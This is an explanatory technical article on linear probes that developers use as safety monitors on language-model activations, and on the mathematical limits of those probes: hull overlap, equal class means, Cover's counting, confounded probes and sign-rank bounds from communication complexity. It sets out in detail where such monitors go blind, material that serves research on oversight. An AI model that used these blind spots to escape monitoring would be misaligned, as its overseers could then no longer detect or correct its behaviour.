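# Communication complexity limits on what linear monitors can detect inside neural networks

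## What does a linear monitor read, and what would limit it?

A linear monitor is a detector that works on the internal state of a neural network. While the network processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers. The monitor multiplies each number in such a list by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and raises a flag if the total exceeds a threshold. AI developers use these detectors to catch dangerous requests and misbehaving models. Communication complexity is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. Some of its theorems are also geometric results that set a minimum on how many numbers per input a collection of linear detectors needs for all of them to be right. The nearest published applications concern how language models store features and how vector-based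 search retrieves documents. Applying the theorems to safety monitors is therefore an inference, and it depends on exactly what a monitor has access to.

### Weighted sums, half-spaces, margin and rank

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text in tokens (words or pieces of words). An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position. It is usually taken from the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's embedding (its vector before any processing) and the outputs of all layers so far. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A direction in this space can carry meaning, but individual coordinates have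 no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behaviour.

Each layer also takes its input from the stream through weighted sums, so a linear monitor does roughly what the next layer does first. This is some reason to expect useful properties to show up in weighted sums, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because the layer then combines its sums nonlinearly.

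The detector comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their "probes" to thermometers because probes are trained separately from the network and never influence it. Here, "linear probe" and "linear monitor" mean the same thing.

Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates, and a monitor has weights 3 and 4 and threshold 5. An input with activation (4, 1) scores 3·4 + 4·1 = 16, so the monitor flags it. An input with activation (1, 0) scores 3 and passes. The points that score exactly 5 form a straight line, and the monitor flags everything on one side of it. With more coordinates, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension less than the space around it, and the region on one side is called a half-space. The weights set the direction along which the monitor measures, and the threshold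 sets where the hyperplane lies along that direction. The monitor uses only the score, so it cannot distinguish (4, 1) from (0, 4), which also scores 16.

Margin measures how far the points lie from the line that separates them. The scale must be fixed first, because multiplying the weights and the threshold by ten multiplies every score by ten without moving the line. The convention is to treat the threshold as one more weight, on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, and then to scale every vector to length one. In the example, the weights become (3, 4, −5) and the activations become (4, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The scores are 11 and −2, and dividing each by the lengths of the weight and activation vectors gives about 0.37 and −0.2. The margin of this monitor on these two inputs is the smaller distance, 0.2.

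Real prompts have many tokens, and a common design averages the score over all of them. The result is still linear, since the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the average activation. Concatenating the activations of several layers also keeps the monitor linear and only lengthens its input vector.

Several monitors can read the same activation. Their scores form a table with one row per monitor and one column per input. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. On the activations (4, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), a monitor with weights (3, 4) scores 16, 3 and 8, and a monitor with weights (1, −1) scores 3, 1 and −2. A monitor with weights (4, 3) scores 19, 4 and 6, which are the sums of the two rows above, because its weights are the sum of the first two pairs. Every other pair of weights is also some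 mix of those two pairs, so even a table of a thousand monitors would have rank at most 2. In general, monitors on d-coordinate activations produce tables of rank at most d, or d + 1 after one subtracts each monitor's threshold from its row.

A low-rank monitor is a detector that receives only the projection of the activation onto a few chosen directions. If there are 20 directions, any weighted sum of them lies in a 20-dimensional space, however wide the residual stream is.

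### Why developers use them

Linear monitors are attractive because they add little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that running the network already produces the activations, so the only extra work is the probe. For a probe on the last token, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts about 2H arithmetic operations, where H is the number of coordinates. A separate monitoring model with P parameters that rereads a text of L tokens needs about 2PL. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate a few hundred thousand operations per token for a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model, against about eight billion for a small external classifier. The gap in running time is smaller but still large. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*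 (2026) reports 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the model's own pass over the text and 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate safety classifiers.

A linear monitor saves compute only if it reads activations from the network that is already running, because getting them from a second model means running the text through that model too.

The three leading American developers have all adopted the method. In the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to compute. Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring.

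### Four ways to miss a property

Suppose such a monitor misses something it ought to catch. Quite different faults could lie behind the miss, and they call for different repairs.

The activation may not contain the information at all. Cunningham and colleagues consider two conversations that open with the same harmless passage, after which one turns harmful. The network processes text from left to right, so its activations are identical throughout the shared passage, and no detector of any kind can tell the conversations apart there. Later processing also cannot restore information that an earlier stage has dropped, because computing on data never increases the information it carries about something else. Alain and Bengio invoke this result, known as the data processing inequality.

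A layer can also contain information that a weighted sum cannot extract. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to identify the object in each picture. The probes were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last. The network computes the later layers from the early ones, so the later layers cannot hold more information about the picture. The error fell because they arrange that information in a form that a weighted sum can use more accurately.

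*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from language models. Some models place the days of the week on a circle. A straight cut divides a circle into two unbroken arcs, so a linear monitor confined to that plane could separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In another case, a network learned from transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy on whether a stone was black or white, but 99% on whether it was "mine" or "yours". A stone's colour follows from its ownership and whose turn it is, so the network very probably held the information needed to work out the colour, but in a form that no single weighted sum could combine.

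Sometimes linearity is the least of the trouble, because no efficient algorithm of any shape extracts the property. The standard illustration is encryption. Anyone with unlimited computing power can recover the plain text of an RSA message from the encrypted text and the public key, so in the classical sense both texts carry the same information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, observe that a realistic reader still gets almost nothing from the encrypted version. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the same situation for a linear reader, who gains usable information only once some other function has decrypted the message. A small neural network could sort out the days on the circle. It would not help with the cipher. (A weighted sum is itself an efficient algorithm, so anything computationally hidden is also linearly unreadable,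 but not the other way round.)

A linear monitor can also fail because its training data did not lead training to the right weights, even though those weights exist. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted to short inputs do badly on long ones. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations and then added as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run. Performance improved with the same activations and the same type of detector, so better weights had already been available before those examples were added.

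Xu and colleagues offer a definition that separates most of these faults. Fix a class V of predictors. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest average prediction error (in logarithmic units) that a member of V can reach on a property Y with no input, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can reach given the activation X. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

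If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, and a value of zero means that the activation lacks the information. If V contains only efficient algorithms, a value near zero alongside high mutual information means that the information is present but hard to extract, as in an encrypted message. If V contains only linear predictors, a value near zero when efficient algorithms do well means that the information is arranged in a way that linear predictors can't use. Training on a finite sample adds estimation error. For suitable classes V, the gap between the V-information measured on N samples and its true value shrinks roughly like 1/√N, provided the samples come from the distribution that the monitor will face. A probe trained only on short inputs doesn't meet this condition when it is applied to a long one.

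Theorems about rank concern only how a shortage of dimensions can keep a linear monitor from reading information that is present. They don't determine whether the information is there, what a more sophisticated detector could compute, or whether training finds the weights. For example, each of a million inputs can be given its own number on a line, which takes one coordinate and loses no information. A lookup table keyed to that number could quickly answer any yes-or-no question about the inputs, but a linear monitor could only separate the numbers above some threshold from those below it.

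### These activations, or any activations?

Linear readability covers two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a linear monitor can detect a given property from the activations that a particular network produces. The second is whether any network could assign d-coordinate activations to the inputs in a way that makes a whole family of properties linearly readable.

The answers differ in a small example. An AI agent has access to a user's files, and we want to monitor three properties across four possible episodes. The table has +1 where a property holds and −1 where it does not.

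| Property | A: asked, deleted | B: asked, not deleted | C: not asked, deleted | D: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a deletion | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The agent deleted something | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The agent did as asked | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a network uses one coordinate for the request and one for the action, so that A is at (1, 1), B at (1, −1), C at (−1, 1) and D at (−1, −1). A linear monitor can read the first two properties directly from the coordinates, but no linear monitor can read "the agent did as asked". A and D add up to (0, 0), and so do B and C, so for any weights, the scores of A and D have the same total as the scores of B and C. Therefore A and D cannot both exceed a threshold that B and C both fail to exceed.

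Another network might put A at (0, 2), B at (−2, −1), C at (2, −1) and D at (0, 0). Weights (−3, 2) with threshold 2 flag exactly A and B. Weights (3, 2) with the same threshold flag A and C, and weights (0, 1) with threshold −0.5 flag A and D. Two coordinates are therefore enough for all three properties, even though a linear monitor can't detect one of them in the first network's two coordinates. One coordinate is not enough, however the episodes are arranged, because a threshold that leaves two episodes on each side must separate the two lowest from the two highest, and that split matches only one of the three properties.

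Sign-rank is the least rank of any real table whose signs match a given table of +1s and −1s. It addresses only whether some choice of activations would let linear monitors work. For a single property, one always would, since the network could set one coordinate to +1 or −1 to indicate the property. Sign-rank therefore can't show that a particular property is beyond linear monitors. For a large enough family of properties, it can show that linear monitors must miss at least one, however the network arranges its d coordinates, but not which one. This follows directly from the definitions. For a residual stream with tens of thousands of coordinates, the limit matters only for families that need more coordinates than that, but it applies much sooner to a low-rank monitor.

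Whether a linear monitor can read a feature from given activations has to be measured. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a specific model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. To show how much the dataset matters, they cite GloVe, an older set of word vectors, whose accuracy on analogy puzzles was 75% on one benchmark and below 30% on a larger one. Once the model, location, definition and dataset are fixed, one can fit a probe and measure how well it reads the feature. Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so the search for weights cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. If a carefully fitted probe still fails on the inputs used to fit it, the problem is probably in the activations rather than the fitting.

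## When is a single property invisible to a linear monitor?

A given layer of a network maps each input to a point, and a property divides these points into two sets, one for inputs that have the property and one for inputs that don't. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For a finite set of inputs, some linear monitor classifies all of them correctly exactly when the convex hulls of the two sets do not overlap.

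One direction of this criterion holds because the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores. If every harmful input scores above the threshold and every harmless input scores at or below it, the same is true of every point in their respective hulls, so the hulls can't share a point. Conversely, if the hulls don't share a point, a hyperplane separates them. Take the closest pair of points, one from each hull, and place the hyperplane midway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. Neither hull can cross this hyperplane, because it would then contain a point closer to the other hull's point than the one in the pair.

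So a single shared point proves that no weights work, and further training can't help. If a dataset with d coordinates is not separable, some subset of at most d + 2 inputs is also not separable, so those inputs are enough to prove it.

### The exclusive-or example

The file-deleting agent is a small example of overlapping hulls. The episodes where it did as asked sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the episodes where it didn't sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two hulls are the diagonals of a square, which cross at (0, 0), so a linear monitor can get at most three of the four episodes right. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", because the agent failed to do as asked exactly when there was a request without a deletion or a deletion without a request.

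Now project the four points onto the direction (1, 2). The episodes where the agent did as asked score 3 and −3, and the others score −1 and 1. A rule that flags every score with an absolute value above 2 is right all four times. The direction therefore carries the property completely, although no linear threshold on it can read the property. (Some directions do lose it. On (1, 0), the episodes at (1, 1) and (1, −1) get the same score, so no rule of any shape can tell them apart.)

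In practice, how well such a rule works depends on the noise. If each coordinate carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2, the absolute-value rule misclassifies about 1% of inputs. At 0.5 it misclassifies about 19%, while a rule that compares the signs of the two coordinates misclassifies only about 4%. The error also depends on the direction. Projecting onto (1, 1) instead gives scores of 2, −2, 0 and 0, which are farther apart relative to the noise, and a cut at absolute value 1 lowers the error from 19% to 12%.

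Trained networks contain similar arrangements. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that uses concentric shells to represent concepts such as a token's position. An inner shell lies inside the hull of an outer one, so no hyperplane separates the two. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a milder case, in which probes use a model's activations before it starts to answer to predict whether it will succeed. The probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a random positive input scores higher than a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. On one such task, with GPT-OSS-20B set to reason at length, a linear probe reached 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. But when the task was to predict a success rate, the small network held up worse than the linear probe, so some of the signal may have become harder for any probe to read.

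### When the class averages coincide

Overlapping hulls rule out a perfect monitor, but most useful monitors are imperfect. A stricter condition comes from concept erasure, which edits activations so that classifiers can no longer find a chosen concept, such as gender. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant, under any convex loss, exactly when the two classes have the same average activation:

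$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 0]$$

X is the activation and Z is the property. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss that probe training usually minimises. When the condition holds, the activations "linearly guard" the property. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) had defined guardedness using the V-information of Xu and colleagues. Under that definition, a property is guarded when the activations give a restricted class of predictors almost no usable information about it.

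The proof uses the fact that the average of a convex penalty over a set of scores is at least the penalty at their average (Jensen's inequality). Replacing every activation with its class average therefore never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class averages coincide, the replacement moves every input to the same point, where the predictor gives one constant answer, so the original predictor did no better than that constant. If the averages differ, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the weights, taken at the best constant predictor, is proportional to the difference between the averages. A small step along that difference therefore improves on the best constant.

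If the four deletion episodes are equally common, both classes average to (0, 0), so the activations guard the property and logistic regression would return weights of zero. A monitor that adds the two coordinates and flags totals above 1 is still right on three of the four episodes, while a constant answer is right on two. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. It changes abruptly at the threshold and does not depend on how far a score lies beyond it.

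The gap can be much larger. Suppose 100 harmless inputs sit at 0 on a line, 99 harmful inputs sit at 1, and one harmful input sits at −99. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression again returns a weight of zero, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 199 of the 200 inputs correctly. Equal averages are therefore better evidence of what standard training will find than of what a linear monitor could do.

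*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar observation about AUROC. After erasure, some linear score may still rank the classes better than chance, but a probe that fully minimises a strictly convex loss outputs a constant, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the data used for erasure. The paper limits this guarantee to that data because the averages of new inputs may differ.

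Whether the averages coincide also depends on the inputs one averages over. Among the episodes in which the user asked for a deletion, "did as asked" means the same as "deleted something", and the second coordinate gives it directly. The same effect occurs in image models, where He and colleagues erased one facial attribute at a time from the embeddings of four models, across 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same value of the other attribute. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube remained detectable after erasure among patients with the same diagnosis.

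Several linear scores together can also recover a property that none of them can recover alone. Ravfogel and colleagues take points in the four quadrants of a plane, labeled in an exclusive-or pattern, and compute one linear score per quadrant. The highest score identifies the quadrant, which determines the label. Picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, so the combination is not a linear monitor, even though each score is linear.

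### Too many dimensions, too few examples

A linear monitor can also succeed on its training data when there is nothing to find. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling N points a hyperplane can reproduce. The result is usually named after him, although he traced the argument back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli. With d coordinates and a free threshold, the number is

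$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

out of 2^N possible labellings. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which for more than d points means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane.

We can count the separable labellings for hyperplanes through the origin by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, and in both ways if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the count for N + 1 points in d dimensions is the count for N points in d dimensions plus the count for N points in d − 1. A free threshold acts as one extra dimension.

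For three points in the plane, the formula gives 8, which is all the possible labellings. For four points, it gives 14 of the 16. On the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are exclusive or and its negation.

In d dimensions, a hyperplane can reproduce every binary labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position. A linear monitor on a layer with 4,096 coordinates can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 such inputs, including labels from coin flips. The share of labellings that are linearly separable falls from about 98% at 8,000 inputs to half at 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400. A perfect fit to a few hundred labelled conversations is therefore almost no evidence that the layer represents the property.

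Cover also asked when the training data determine the label of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both classify the training data correctly give it different labels. For random separable labels in a large number of dimensions d, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the training set has more than about 2d examples. By his formula, about half of new points are ambiguous with 3d examples, and about a ninth with 10d.

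These figures describe random labels, and real properties are usually easier to separate linearly. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that two well-separated clusters are linearly separable however many points they contain. Training methods that place the hyperplane midway between such clusters can generalise from far fewer examples than the count suggests.

Still, the problem shows up in practice. In *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the training examples were perfectly separable in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. But on new examples from HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, the probe's accuracy at the best layer was only 74–79%, depending on the model.

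Testing on new inputs exposes this kind of memorisation. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three vision-language models. Probes trained on these labels averaged 48–49% accuracy on held-out examples, while a probe that distinguished real images from noise reached at least 99% at its best layer. Labels drawn independently for each input can't be predicted for new ones, so the near-chance result mainly confirms that the test has no leak.

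Held-out data is a weaker safeguard if the random labels repeat. In the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced for language probes, every occurrence of a word gets the same random label, so a probe that memorises each word's label also does well on new sentences. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this and earlier work as evidence that high dimension can let linear probes score well on meaningless tasks.

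### What does a probe's score show?

*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus after years of debate about probe results, which is that accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control and that a negative result is weak evidence that a property is absent. A powerful enough nonlinear probe could compute any property that follows from the input, so we may learn little about the network from its success. This is one reason to prefer linear probes for studying representations. The concern matters less for monitoring, where a correct flag is useful whether the network or the probe computed the property.

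A probe can score well by detecting a confound instead of the property it was trained to find. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy in cross-validation. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from shuffled labels, made chance an unlikely explanation (p < 0.0002). But the probes had learned to distinguish the tasks' formats. Neither test could reveal this, because format was correlated with reasoning type throughout the dataset. A monitor that relied on format in the same way would fail on harmful requests in an unfamiliar format.

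A probe can also read a real property that plays little part in the model's behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components drove a probe's score and which drove the model's output. Removing components that mattered only for the score rarely changed the model's text, while removing those that mattered only for the output always changed the text but barely moved the score. This is tolerable for a monitor as long as the property and the behaviour keep occurring together, but the score alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

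Low scores are just as hard to interpret. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes to detect demographic attributes such as gender in six language models. When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "he" or "she", AUROC was 1.0 for every model and attribute. With the same models and type of probe, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of sentences contained a marker.

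Most of the drop follows from simple arithmetic. Let α be the share of sentences with a marker, and suppose markers are easy to read. A probe can then rank a positive and a negative sentence correctly if at least one of them has a marker. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², the ranking is a coin flip. The best possible AUROC is therefore

$$1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

which is 0.755 at α = 0.3. Hai and Li attribute the rest of the gap to the limited number of training examples. Nonlinear probes face the same ceiling, because no detector can use evidence that isn't there. With 300 examples, detection needed markers in at least 5–6% of them. Below that, they argue, an auditor should report that the test was underpowered rather than that the model is unbiased. The same caution seems right for a safety probe that finds no sign of deception in a dataset where few of the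 activations carry any.

They also identify a limit specific to linear probes. If the activations lie on a sphere, a linear probe measures straight-line distance through the sphere, which can't exceed the diameter however far apart the classes are along the surface. If a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one on held-out data, that therefore suggests the shape of the representation is limiting the linear probe. If both do badly, the cause is more likely to be missing evidence or too little training data.

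### Why sign-rank is silent about one property

None of these failures involves sign-rank. A single property gives a table with one row, so the table's sign-rank is always 1, and some arrangement of the inputs makes the property linear.

Adding a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two makes exclusive or visible to a linear monitor. This coordinate is 1 in episodes where the agent did as asked and −1 otherwise, so a threshold at 0 detects the property. Networks can learn this kind of change themselves. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines sequence models trained on parity (whether a count is odd), which extends exclusive or to many inputs. Linear probes read the answer from the models' activations with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes on shuffled labels stayed at 50%.

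With the third coordinate, the four episodes form the corners of a tetrahedron. A plane can separate them however they are labeled, so all 16 possible properties of these episodes are linear at once. When inputs far outnumber coordinates, most properties are not linear in any given arrangement. With a million inputs and 4,096 coordinates, Cover's formula allows fewer than 2^39,000 of the 2^1,000,000 possible properties to be linear in any one arrangement. Each of the others is linear in some different arrangement, so a limit that holds for every arrangement has to come from tables with many rows.

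## How does communication complexity set the number of dimensions a monitor needs?

A property matrix is a table of +1s and −1s, like the one for the deletion episodes, with one row per property and one column per input. Its sign-rank is the lowest rank of any real matrix with the same signs. The number of coordinates a network needs for linear monitors to read every property in the table without error is within one of the sign-rank.

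To see why, suppose that a network gives input x an activation v_x with d coordinates, and that the monitor for property p has weights w_p and threshold t_p. The amounts by which scores exceed thresholds form a matrix with entries

$$S_{p,x} = w_p \cdot v_x - t_p$$

If every monitor is right on every input, S has the same signs as the property matrix. (After a tiny increase in the threshold, no score falls exactly on it.) The rank of S is at most d + 1, so the sign-rank of the property matrix is too. Conversely, any matrix of rank r factors into one vector for each row and one for each column, each with r coordinates. If the matrix has the same signs as the property matrix, the column vectors could serve as activations and the row vectors as monitor weights, with a threshold of 0. The smallest number of activation coordinates needed for every monitor to be right is therefore the sign-rank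 or one less.

Thresholds can reduce the number of coordinates needed by one, but they don't always. The deletion table has sign-rank 3, but two coordinates were enough with thresholds. Without thresholds, the three monitors' lines would all pass through the origin and cut the plane into six sectors. Opposite sectors give opposite answers on all three properties, so the six sectors cover only three of the four pairs of opposite answer combinations, and the four episodes need one combination from each pair. Thresholds make no difference when n properties occur in every combination across 2^n inputs. The sign-rank is n, and monitors with thresholds also need n coordinates, because n hyperplanes cut a space of n − 1 dimensions into at most 2^n − 1 regions, one fewer than the number of combinations.

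Learning theorists call the same quantity "dimension complexity". *UPPcc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (Bun and Juvekar, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of feature maps such that every property in a class is the sign of some weighted sum of them. A feature map here is any function from inputs to numbers, including one computed by a network of any depth, so adding layers or training longer does not relax the limit.

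The same limit applies to low-rank monitors, because the projections onto r fixed directions are themselves an activation with r coordinates. If all the monitors share these directions, r must be at least the sign-rank minus one. If each monitor has its own directions, the bound applies to the dimension of the space that all the directions span together.

### The two-party game

In communication complexity, the same number comes from a game. Alice has an input, Bob has a property, and both know the whole property matrix. Bob must say whether his property holds for Alice's input. Alice could always send the index of her input, which takes 25 bits if there are about 33 million inputs.

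Unbounded-error communication only requires Bob to answer correctly with probability above one half for every input and property, by however small a margin. Both players may flip coins, and a protocol is measured by the largest number of bits they ever exchange. *The Unbounded-Error Communication Complexity of symmetric XOR functions* (2017) describes this model as stronger than the usual deterministic, randomized and quantum ones, so a lower bound on the number of bits needed in this model also applies to those.

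Each player's coins must be hidden from the other. If Alice and Bob saw the same coins, one bit would be enough for any table. The coins would pick an input at random, and Alice would tell Bob whether it was hers. If it was, Bob would know the answer, and otherwise he would guess, so he would be right slightly more than half the time.

Paturi and Simon, who introduced the model in 1986, proved that its cost U depends only on sign-rank:

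$$U(A) = \log_2 \operatorname{signrank}(A) \pm O(1)$$

In *Unbounded-Error One-Way Classical and Quantum Communication Complexity*, Iwama, Nishimura and colleagues (2007) found the exact number of bits needed when only Alice sends messages. If k is the smallest number of coordinates that linear monitors with thresholds need, Alice must send log₂(k + 1) bits, rounded up. Letting Bob reply saves at most one bit.

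To turn vectors into a protocol, Alice sends the name of a single coordinate, chosen at random. Take the earlier monitor with weights (3, 4) and threshold 5, and let Alice's activation be (4, 1). She appends a 1 for the threshold, which gives (4, 1, 1), and names each coordinate with probability proportional to its size: 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Bob's extended weights are (3, 4, −5). When he receives the name of a coordinate, he divides its weight by 10, which is twice his largest weight in absolute value, adds one half, and answers yes with that probability. The three probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0, so he answers yes with overall probability

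$$\tfrac{4}{6}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) \approx 0.68$$

For the activation (1, 0), which the monitor passes, the same procedure gives 0.4. In general,

$$\Pr[\text{yes}] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w \cdot v - t}{2\alpha\beta}$$

where α is the sum of Alice's extended coordinates and β is Bob's largest extended weight in absolute value. The probability is above one half exactly when the score exceeds the threshold. If some coordinates are negative, the players first add a constant to every coordinate of every activation and adjust the thresholds to match. With d coordinates Alice has d + 1 possible messages, so an activation with 4,096 coordinates gives a 13-bit protocol.

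The reverse construction starts from a protocol in which Alice sends c bits. Each input's activation is the list of probabilities that Alice sends each of the 2^c possible messages. Each property's monitor has one weight per message, equal to Bob's probability of answering yes to that message minus one half. Because Alice's probabilities add up to 1, the weighted sum is the overall probability of yes minus one half. This is positive exactly where the property holds, so the sign-rank is at most 2^c.

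If Bob may reply, the probability of any particular exchange is the product of one factor that depends only on Alice's input and another that depends only on Bob's property. Each possible exchange then adds at most 1 to the rank. The probability factors this way only because neither player sees the other's coin flips.

So the number of coordinates corresponds to the number of different messages, and the number of bits needed is its logarithm. This means a few bits can go a long way. Iwama and colleagues show that 12 bits are enough for Bob to guess any one of 4,095 independent yes-or-no attributes with probability above one half, but not any one of 4,096. Their explicit scheme guarantees a success rate of only about 50.006%. Similarly, a linear monitor can satisfy the definition of sign-rank even if it separates two groups of inputs by only a tiny distance.

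A protocol that uses little communication proves that few coordinates are enough, sometimes even for a very large family of properties. Consider a million inputs and, for each one, the property "the input is exactly this one". Lecture notes from Boston University place the inputs evenly around a circle and draw a line just inside the tangent at each point. Each line separates one input from all the others, so two coordinates and a two-bit message are enough. The properties "the conversation has more than t tokens", one for each t, need only one coordinate, the conversation's length. The number of properties alone therefore doesn't determine how many dimensions they need.

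### Most tables need many dimensions

A counting argument shows that low sign-rank is exceptional. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, describe an N by N matrix of rank r as the product of an N by r matrix and an r by N matrix. Each entry is then a quadratic polynomial in 2Nr unknown numbers. A theorem of Warren limits how many patterns of signs such polynomials can produce as the unknowns vary, and here it gives at most

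$$\left(\frac{4eN}{r}\right)^{2Nr}$$

For 100,000 properties and 100,000 inputs, an activation with 4,096 coordinates allows r = 4,097. By the formula, linear monitors on such a layer can reproduce at most about 2^6,600,000,000 of the 2^10,000,000,000 possible tables, which is almost none of them.

But a typical table has random labels, and nobody needs to monitor a property like that. The argument also doesn't identify any specific table with high sign-rank. Alon, Frankl and Rödl made an early version of it in 1985, but Forster proved a strong lower bound for an explicit table only in 2002.

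### Forster's bound

For a property matrix A with m rows and n columns, Forster's bound is

$$\operatorname{signrank}(A) \ge \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. It is large when many rows follow a common pattern. If every entry is +1, the norm is √(mn) and the bound is only 1.

We assume that k coordinates are enough and work out how small k can be. Let u_p be the weights for property p, with the threshold absorbed into them, and let v_x be the activation for input x. We scale every vector to length one, which can change the size of a score but not its sign, because the scaling factors are positive.

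One can apply an invertible linear map to all the activations and compensate in the weights, so that every score stays the same. Forster's main lemma shows that some such map, followed by rescaling to length one, spreads the activations evenly in all directions. (It requires every k of the activations to be linearly independent, but tiny shifts that change no sign can arrange this.) Evenly here means that for every vector u of length one,

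$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} (u \cdot v_x)^2 = \frac{1}{k}$$

A score between vectors of length one lies between −1 and 1, so its absolute value is at least its square. The average absolute score over the whole table is therefore at least 1/k, and the total is at least mn/k.

The spectral norm ‖A‖ bounds the same total from above. Since each score has the sign of the matching entry of A, the total absolute score equals the sum of A_{p,x}(u_p · v_x) over all properties and inputs. Coordinate i contributes at most ‖A‖ times the length of the vector of all i-th weights times the length of the vector of all i-th activation values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the k contributions add up to at most ‖A‖√(mn). Hence mn/k ≤ ‖A‖√(mn), which rearranges to k ≥ √(mn)/‖A‖.

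If few dimensions are enough, then some arrangement has a large average margin, but a small spectral norm rules out a large average margin in any number of dimensions. Bun and Juvekar use a general form of this argument, in which the sign-rank is at least 1 divided by the best average margin. The lower bound comes from geometry, and its proof doesn't use the communication game. Communication complexity contributes the equivalence between messages and dimensions.

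### The parity family

Forster's bound is strongest for the table of parity properties. This family has one property for each set of attributes, which is true when an odd number of the attributes in the set hold. With b attributes, there are 2^b properties and 2^b combinations of attributes that an input can have. "The agent did as asked" is true when "asked" and "deleted" are both true or both false, so it is their parity with the sign reversed.

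Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the combinations. Some attribute belongs to one set and not the other, and switching it changes one parity but not the other, so the combinations pair off into one agreement and one disagreement each. The rows are therefore perpendicular, and the matrix, known as a Hadamard matrix, lengthens every vector by exactly √(2^b). Forster's bound becomes

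$$\operatorname{signrank} \ge \frac{2^b}{2^{b/2}} = 2^{b/2}$$

The true sign-rank is higher than Forster's bound in the small cases that mathematicians have settled. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices*, used an exhaustive computer check to show that the sign-rank for three attributes is exactly 5, while Forster's bound gives 3. The sign-rank for four attributes is 6 or 7.

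Small cases also give upper bounds for large ones. The parity table for two groups of attributes consists of all products of an entry from one group's table with an entry from the other's. Ranks multiply under this operation, so the sign-rank of the combined table is at most the product of the two sign-ranks. Splitting 25 attributes into six groups of four and one left over gives an upper bound of 7⁶ × 2 = 235,298 on the sign-rank.

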